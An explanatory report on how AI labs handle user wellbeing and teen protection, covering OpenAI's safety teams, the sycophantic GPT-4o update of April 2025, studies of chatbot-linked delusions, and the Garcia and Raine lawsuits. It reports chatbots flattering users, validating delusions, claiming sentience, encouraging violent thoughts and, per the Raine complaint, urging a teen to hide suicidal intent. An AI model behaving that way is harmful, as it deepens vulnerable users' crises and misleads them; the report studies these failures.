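# User wellbeing and teen protection as safety work at AI labs since 2025

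## What safety teams at AI labs did before 2025

User wellbeing and teen protection, as AI companies use the terms, concern how a chatbot affects the people who talk to it. They cover whether it responds well to someone who is suicidal, whether it feeds a delusion, whether a lonely person comes to rely on it and neglects friends and sleep, and whether children get a version suitable for them. A chatbot here means a product such as ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI launched in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, software that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing and that developers have then trained further to hold a conversation.

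For roughly two years after that launch, user wellbeing and teen protection were a small part of what AI companies published about safety. From 2025, deaths and mental-health crises linked to chatbot conversations led to lawsuits, official investigations and new laws, and the companies responded with a series of new measures. Readers need to know what safety staff were doing before then to judge how well those measures work and how much of the labs' safety effort they took up.

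### Four kinds of safety work

Safety work at an AI company includes several jobs that have little in common from day to day. One is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue the goals their developers intend. In a statement for a British government summit, OpenAI (2023) said it regarded this problem as unsolved. Developers steer current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. This works while the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one, but OpenAI expected it to fail for systems much smarter than the judges. It asked its alignment researchers to build an automated researcher of nearly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to put it to work on the problem.

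Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers checked it for catastrophic risks by comparing its answers to questions about weapons of mass destruction with results from ordinary search engines. GPT-4 made some of the research several hours faster, but OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough by itself to let someone build such a weapon. In December of that year, OpenAI (2023) made such tests a formal procedure in its Preparedness Framework. Staff score each model from low to critical on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on persuasion, and on the model's ability to act autonomously. They score it with and without safeguards, and the company may release it only if the score with safeguards is medium or lower. Other developers adopted comparable documents called "responsible scaling policies".

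Of those categories, persuasion is the closest to a user's state of mind. But OpenAI assessed it in terms of opinion articles, scams and elections, and did not include the effect of months of conversation on one isolated person. A later revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A single suicide falls outside that definition by design. OpenAI added that its other safeguards also address harms below that threshold.

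Much of what safety teams at AI labs did before 2025 was trust and safety work, which protects a product's users from harm and abuse through rules, detection and enforcement. This work predates chatbots, and social networks have employed people to do it for years. A typical task is finding images of child sexual abuse. In 2023, OpenAI began using a detection tool from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to catch such material when users tried to upload it to its image products, and to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States (OpenAI, 2024).

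Model policy is the work of deciding how a model should answer sensitive requests and training it to do so. If a user writes that they no longer want to live, for example, model policy staff decide whether the model should keep talking, what it should ask, when it should give the number of a crisis line, and what it must never supply. They then turn those decisions into written guidance and training examples. OpenAI's Model Policy team develops the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave. Trust and safety staff mostly deal with how people use the product, while model policy staff work on its responses. Both are responsible for cases involving suicidal teenagers, and before 2025 it was not obvious at most companies which should take the lead.

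### How OpenAI divided the work in 2023

OpenAI had a trust and safety team to keep its models and products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content, according to *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024). The team's head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023, and OpenAI spent months looking for a successor. It appears to have quietly dropped the search in the weeks after Sam Altman, whom the board had fired as chief executive in November, was reinstated. According to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, OpenAI replaced the team with three others, called Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness.

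The Decoder grouped the three teams by the models they worked on. Safety Systems worked on current models, Preparedness on frontier models (the most capable ones in development), and Superalignment on hypothetical systems that would surpass people. In the terms above, Superalignment did alignment research and Preparedness tested for catastrophic risks. Safety Systems handled everything else, including protecting users' privacy and stopping models from giving out false information, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

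"Split" is a slightly misleading word, because the old trust and safety team's duties probably passed mainly to Safety Systems rather than being divided equally among the three teams. Safety Systems also did a good deal of technical research on making models safe to release, and trust and safety work would no longer have had its own department head. OpenAI's October 2023 statement for the British summit, which predates Altman's firing, already includes all three teams. It describes Safety Systems as an existing group and the other two as new ventures with their own purposes.

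The new arrangement was also short-lived. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and moved the remaining members into broader research, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI made further changes after that, and in August 2026 it redistributed its Preparedness work. The company insisted to TNW that this did not amount to disbanding the team (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

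The best single record of OpenAI's priorities just before 2025 is the list of ten safety practices it published in May 2024. The list starts with testing before release and includes alignment research, monitoring for abuse, election integrity, security and board oversight. It also includes protecting children, but apart from a general mention of guardrails, the detail there is about abuse imagery and work with child-safety organisations. Mental health, suicide and emotional reliance (an attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace relationships, duties or wellbeing) do not appear. Their absence doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI was working on how ChatGPT answered people in distress, but it suggests that the company did not yet count the subject among the things it wanted governments to know about. A more recent OpenAI job advertisement for an engineer in Safety Systems does give mental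 health as an example of the sensitive areas the work covers.

### Three layers of protection

A lab can build safeguards into the model itself, into software that monitors the conversation, and into the product around both. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the usual term for combining them, "defense in depth", which means using several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

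Training changes how the model itself tends to respond. Staff decide what a good answer looks like, collect or write examples, have people or other models grade the model's attempts, train it on the results and test it on new conversations. The improvement then applies wherever the model is used, including in other companies' products. But training can't guarantee good answers. A model that answers well in a short test may answer worse late in a long conversation, and no one can inspect the model to find the rule it is following. Training also takes longer than changing a setting, and it doesn't improve older models still in use.

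A classifier is a model that sorts text or accounts into categories, such as "possible suicide risk" or "probably under 18". It usually runs alongside the chatbot and scores the messages between user and model. When the score crosses a threshold, the system may block a reply, hand the conversation to a different model or alert a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Research and releases* includes recent work on classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activity instead of its words and can help interrupt a reply while the model is still producing it. Engineers can adjust a threshold in an afternoon without changing the chatbot, but choosing the threshold is hard because the events that matter are rare.

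When suicide risk is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves a real risk of suicide, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about eleven in twelve alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the chatbot's next reply more careful, but it is much harder to justify if the alarm sends a message to a parent or brings in the police. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the classifier then misses more of the people in danger.

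Product features are everything the company builds around the model, such as age limits, account settings, break reminders, helpline links and parental controls. Their advantage is that they, like a setting that switches a chatbot off at night, don't rely on how well the model understands a conversation. But the company has to know whose account it is, and somebody has to turn the feature on.

The layers depend on one another. Age prediction uses a classifier to decide which product settings an account gets, and those settings may require responses that the model can give only if it has been trained to. When OpenAI published a set of teen-safety policies for other developers to use with classifiers, it advised them to add product design, user controls and monitoring rather than rely on the policies alone.

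### How many people use chatbots, and how young they are

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to its consumer product lead, Adam Fry, in Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026). At that size, even a rare problem can affect many people. If one user in a thousand showed signs of a crisis in a given week, that would be 1.2 million people.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them daily, and 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year before. One in ten turned to chatbots for emotional support, and fewer did so for companionship. *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that just 3% of adults used Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and whose name recurs in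 the lawsuits. Because these figures cover only adults, they are a poor guide to Character.AI, which worries people mainly because of its younger users.

The newest American figures for children come from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and published the results in October 2026 in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

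| Group | Have used an AI chatbot or companion | Use one at least weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Age 9 | 36% | not given |
| Ages 9 to 12 | nearly half | 26% |
| Age 13 | 73% | not given |
| Ages 13 to 17 | 77% | 47% |

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but more than a third of the nine-year-olds surveyed had used one anyway. Yet only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and just 4% of all the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without.

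Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital studied what about 16,000 minors and young adults, aged 15 to 22 and living in 16 countries, use AI for. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether lonely people seek out chatbots, whether chatbots change people's social lives, or whether something else causes both.

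OpenAI emphasizes homework. According to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in any given week. The figure comes from a company arguing that teenagers should keep their access, but it is compatible with all of Gallup's findings, since the same student may ask about both algebra and a break-up.

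### What "workload" means, and why it is hard to see

Comparing this work with alignment research requires a measure of effort. "Workload" here covers the number of people assigned to a problem, the attention senior leaders give it, the time researchers spend on it, and the computing power it uses. A problem can rank high on one of these and low on another. Parental controls take designers, engineers and lawyers but hardly any computing power. An alignment experiment on a large model may occupy five people and use a great many chips. A lawsuit over a death can take up a chief executive's week without changing any team's headcount.

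AI companies rarely publish such figures. They have little obligation to, and a breakdown by team would interest competitors and give critics something to hold them to. In 2023, for example, OpenAI made an unusually precise pledge to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that June, and less than a year later it disbanded the team. The figures would also be hard to compile because the categories overlap. An engineer who builds a tool for spotting bad answers may be helping both the people working on suicide risk and those working on bioweapons risk.

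Outsiders have therefore tended to learn about these teams indirectly. TechYes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* recounts that during Elon Musk's legal battle with Altman in 2026, the OpenAI board member Zico Kolter said about 200 people worked on safety and described the various teams, but it gives no headcount for any of them. Former employees have provided other information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that colleagues focused on the safety of highly capable future systems were being "increasingly marginalized"; the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Former employees know their own part of a company well but know less about how many people worked in other parts, and those who leave over a disagreement are not a random sample of staff.

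## GPT-4o and the reports of chatbot-linked delusions

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the same month it published the list of ten safety practices that left out mental health. By spring 2025 it was ChatGPT's default model, and reports began to appear of users who had lost touch with reality while talking to it. Chatbot-linked delusions are delusional or manic episodes in which chatbot conversations appear to have played a part. The press calls them "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the name also fits poorly, because the cases mostly involve delusions, not hallucinations or disordered thought.

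### How training on approval produced flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. In a review published a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

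The trouble came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that pushes a model towards answers that score well. The score combines several reward signals, which may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. For the April update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

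A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also press thumbs-up because they enjoyed an answer, and people enjoy agreement. If approving answers earn slightly more thumbs-up than candid ones of the same quality, training pushes the model towards approval everywhere, even when the user is badly wrong and even if nobody intended to produce flattery. OpenAI believed that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

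Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured this preference for agreement in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Across 11 models, they found that AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one of their two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. Training on such ratings will tend to make models more sycophantic.

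The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users. Staff also tested answers about suicide and health, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the company had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

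Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests on several candidates, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish with praise. OpenAI released it anyway. In its review, the company conceded that it had put good test numbers ahead of its testers' unease. It wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

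Users complained at once. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. In its review, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception and made-up facts as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence against a model was testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and said this would become a larger part of its safety work.

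The rollback undid less than it seemed to, because OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known inside the company as GG, that was itself among "the last couple of" updates Altman had called too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. HH, the update that made headlines, was in general use for only a few days, whereas GPT-4o remained the default until August. Harm that built up over weeks of conversation therefore probably had more to do with GG and other versions than with HH.

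### Removal, return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Paying customers protested, and the company restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

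OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. It explained that users could adjust the warmth of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that is a share of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, it is about 800,000 people. The announcement did not mention delusions or suicide, although OpenAI by then faced several lawsuits over the deaths of ChatGPT users. VentureBeat reported that outside developers kept access to GPT-4o, except for the version tuned for chat, which they were due to lose on 16 February.

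OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o upset some users. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) described people grieving on Reddit for their preferred chatbot, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on attempts to recreate it at home. Such grief shows attachment but does not establish emotional reliance, because the attachment may not have displaced anything else in users' lives.

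### How the crises became known

OpenAI received its first warnings in March 2025, before the April update, when Altman and other executives began getting emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The company could not tell how common such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and did not yet search for signs of distress.

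The public learned of the problem largely through Kashmir Hill's reporting in the New York Times. In June 2025 she described a Mr Torres, who had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. ChatGPT told him that the world had been built to contain him, according to the extract in Longreads (2025). By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

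The Human Line Project, a Montreal support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025) reported that leading psychiatrists had seen or reviewed dozens of cases in nine months. One of them, Keith Sakata in San Francisco, had treated 12 patients in hospital and three as outpatients. In January 2026 the New York Times published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, most of them negative (summarised in Becker's Behavioral Health, *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, 2026). None of these counts measures how often such crises happen, because reporters and support groups hear only from people who come forward.

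*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports that the Human Line Project collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the people affected and the rest from people close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the belief. More than half of all the reports mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship, and four described a suicide. About a third mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but this is surely too low because the form for relatives and friends had no question about it. Among people reporting on themselves, the figure was 55%.

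In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. For much of that time, the default model was the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in its April rollback. In April, OpenAI had also let ChatGPT draw on memory from earlier chats. But the dates may instead reflect when the reports were collected. The form went online in August 2025, when such stories were in the news, and people tend to report what has happened to them recently.

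In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. An AI model labelled the messages and agreed moderately well with human raters on a sample. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations went on substantially longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The study had no logs from comparable users who stayed well, so the 80% rate of sycophancy might be ordinary for the same models. Some of the 19 also came through the Human Line Project, so the chat logs, the survey and the count of 300 cases are not fully independent evidence.

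### Case reports and health records

Psychiatric case reports add a clinical examination and sometimes the transcript. They also repeatedly identify possible causes other than the chatbot. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that a chatbot could bring back her dead sibling. She had just had a 36-hour sleep deficit and had started taking stimulants again. The paper also lists a 41-year-old man who was barely sleeping and had previously become psychotic after using steroids and cannabis. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to back up his delusions and contradict his doctors, and they attribute the episode to a substance.

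*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had stopped sleeping, and doctors investigated extensively for a physical illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man already in treatment for a first psychotic episode. He had improved little after six weeks on medication and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

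In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the hospital notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, treated between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. The search found 126 patients, according to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026). Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. It had apparently worsened delusions in 11, worsened suicidal thoughts or involved questions about self-injury in six, and aggravated an eating disorder in five. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as to learn about their symptoms or cope with loneliness. Østergaard believes many more cases went undetected, Aarhus University's *New research* reports, and doctors there did not routinely ask patients about chatbots.

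In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They identified 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use had worsened a psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only harmless chatbot use. The raters concluded that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three.

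Of the 28 cases, 24 dated from after GPT-4o's release. Factors other than the model could have contributed to this share. Nearly 60% of the period searched came after the release, ChatGPT's audience was growing throughout, and clinicians had more reason to record chatbot use once the press had covered the subject. Bergson and colleagues state that their design cannot establish causation.

### What controlled trials found about emotional reliance

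Researchers can test whether chatbots foster attachment, though they cannot ethically try to make people delusional. In March 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues published the first large trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

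These choices made little difference. The expressive voice was associated with slightly lower emotional dependence than text, with a regression coefficient of −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness than free conversation, at 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. Time spent talking predicted worse outcomes more consistently. Heavier daily use was associated with more emotional dependence (0.10), more loneliness (0.03) and less contact with other people (−0.05). But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It took place in the autumn of 2024, months before the sycophantic updates, so it provides little evidence about GPT-4o at its worst.

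In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most users' conversations were neutral or practical, while a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over a thousand ordinary adults can easily miss what is happening to that group.

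In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and prone to simulating emotion. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation.

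The relationship-seeking versions increased people's distress at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the colder ones, the feeling of being understood by 10 points, and the intention to seek AI companionship in future by 6. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model, one extra person comes to want the AI more while liking it less.

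Two results from the same trial are relevant to delusions. A month with a relationship-seeking model raised belief that AI is really conscious by 5 points, while a single conversation did not. This is far from a delusion, but it moves people towards the most common belief in the Human Line Project reports. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats mostly made no difference to attachment or wellbeing.

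Smaller and weaker studies have mixed results. In a 21-day trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with people, but almost two thirds of the sample had dropped out.

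### Did the chatbot cause the delusions?

Most accounts of how a chatbot could cause delusions describe a loop. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot agrees and elaborates. The user then states the idea more firmly, and the chatbot agrees with the firmer version. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) explains that some psychiatrists call this a "technological folie à deux", after the old term for a delusion that two people share. A long conversation gives the belief time to grow, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Memory can also carry the belief from one chat to the next. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

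Repeated agreement from a chatbot could be enough to make a user confident in an odd idea. Suppose the user gives the idea a 1% chance of being true and treats each agreement as modest evidence, twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Each agreement then doubles the odds, and ten in a row raise the user's confidence to about 91%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its agreement is not evidence, and the user's confidence should still be 1%.

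*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulated a similar process and found that even an ideal reasoner, who revises beliefs as probability theory requires, can spiral into delusion. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, presumably because the chatbot can still select the true statements that suit the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested a related idea by asking people to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer.

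Real conversations also provide some evidence of the loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compared two statistical models of chat logs from delusional episodes, one in which only the user influenced the chatbot and one in which each influenced the other. The second model fitted far better. About 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15% of the users'.

The most obvious alternative explanation is existing illness. Many of the patients had an earlier diagnosis, and at Vanderbilt the chatbot mostly seemed to amplify symptoms they already had. But the illness and the chatbot may both be needed to cause the delusions. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerability interacts with a model's sycophancy and its made-up facts. No one can tell from a patient's notes whether a vulnerable person would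 have stayed well for years without the chatbot or fallen ill the next month anyway.

Reverse causation is hard to dismiss. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, talks a great deal and has grand ideas, and a chatbot is available at any hour, so thousands of messages may be a symptom of the episode rather than its cause. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people may all come before a marked deterioration, which is consistent with causation in either direction.

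If one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode in a given year, 800 million ChatGPT users would include 160,000 such people a year even if chatbots were harmless. Some of them would almost certainly discuss their delusions with ChatGPT. A delusion about AI also does not prove that AI caused it, since psychotic patients have long drawn on the technology of their day. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. At Vanderbilt, 28 patients had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use, and 28 others had a psychosis that chatbot use had worsened.

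The available kinds of study rule out different explanations:

| Kind of study | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Press investigations and support-group reports | That such crises never happen | How common they are, and whether they would have happened anyway |
| Case reports | That the person had no real psychiatric illness | Drugs, lost sleep or physical illness as the cause |
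| Chat logs | That users misremember what the chatbot wrote | Whether users who stay well get the same replies |
| Health records | That the cases exist only in the media | Existing illness and reverse causation |
| Repeated surveys | Reverse causation, in part, if use is measured before the outcome | Other differences between users, and the effect of dropouts |
| Simulated conversations | That only an unusual user could draw such replies from a model | Any effect on real people |
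| Randomised trials | Existing illness and reverse causation as explanations of a difference between groups | Rare and severe outcomes such as psychosis |

There is therefore very little evidence that GPT-4o made healthy people psychotic. It includes three of the 28 cases at Vanderbilt, where the raters did not establish which model each patient had used. The evidence is much stronger that sycophantic chatbots worsened delusions in people who were already vulnerable. In experiments, agreement raised people's confidence, chatbots endorsed delusions in the logs, and clinicians in two countries separately found patients whose symptoms fit this explanation. But no study has measured how much of the harm would have happened without a chatbot.

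OpenAI could come closer to an answer than anyone else, because an A/B test that assigns users at random is a randomised trial. The April 2025 test was probably too small and too short to detect rare crises, and the company was not yet looking for them. It has since estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If it gave two versions of a model to a million users each, it could expect about 700 people in each group to show these signs that week, enough to detect a difference of roughly 15% between the versions.

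## The wrongful-death lawsuits: Garcia, Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

In a lawsuit over a death, a judge or jury decides whether one company is probably responsible for one person's death, which is a narrower question than those studied by researchers of chatbot-linked delusions. The decision doesn't require knowing how often such deaths occur. Courts can also obtain evidence that most researchers can't, including complete chat histories, internal test results and messages between staff. By December 2026 families and former users had brought dozens of these suits in the United States, most of them against OpenAI, but the coordinated ChatGPT cases had not reached trial.

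### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, call it the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, she claimed product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and a breach of Florida's deceptive trade practices law.

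The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot is a service and that the First Amendment protects the ideas it expresses as speech. A dismissal would have ended the case before anyone examined how Character.AI was built. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output is speech. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy. Conway therefore did not find that the chatbot had caused Setzer's death, and the defendants could have raised the free speech defense again later.

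Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) emphasises that she rejected a blanket argument about software and kept the claim of strict liability for defective design. An article on Mondaq counters that whether the chatbot was a "product" remained open. Both readings have some basis, because Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about defects in the app, but not for her complaints about ideas the chatbot expressed. A trial would have had to separate the two kinds of complaint.

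That trial never took place. The court refused to allow an early appeal, and by early 2026 the parties had settled, so no court ruled on the merits. A ruling by a federal trial judge in Florida does not bind the California courts hearing most of the cases against OpenAI.

### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide on 11 April. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025), filed for the family, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it about anxiety by late autumn. It alleges that over thousands of chats ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts, presented itself as the only confidant who understood him and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. From January 2025, it alleges, ChatGPT also gave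 him detailed information about methods of suicide.

The Raines make seven legal claims. Four come from two allegations, that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, each made under both strict liability and negligence. The fifth is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a court can order a business to change its practices. The sixth, wrongful death, is for the parents' own loss. The seventh is a survival action, which covers the claims Adam could have brought himself if he had lived. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

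They base the design claims on five features of GPT-4o:

- a memory that stored intimate details about the user
- humanlike expressions of empathy
- sycophancy
- a habit of prolonging conversations
- constant availability, which let it take the place of other people

The family alleges that OpenAI chose these features to make users emotionally dependent, because dependent users would help it dominate the market. They say Altman rushed the May 2024 launch past the company's own safety procedures, and that OpenAI's valuation then rose from $86 billion to $300 billion. They have also sued unnamed employees and investors, who they say took part in that decision or pushed for it.

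According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family also argues that OpenAI could have detected and stopped the dangerous conversations, since it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If OpenAI's classifiers did score Adam's messages as high-risk, as the lawyers say, the company would have to explain why those scores had so little effect.

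In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice relaxed its written guidance on conversations about self-harm in the year before Adam died. They also changed their accusation against the company from recklessness to intentional misconduct.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and then withdrew in spring 2025 cannot have played a part in Adam's death, because he died two weeks before the release was complete. The late-March version that OpenAI restored could have affected only his last weeks. The Raines therefore have to show that GPT-4o was defective in the form it had for most of the previous autumn and winter, when hardly anyone outside OpenAI was complaining about flattery.

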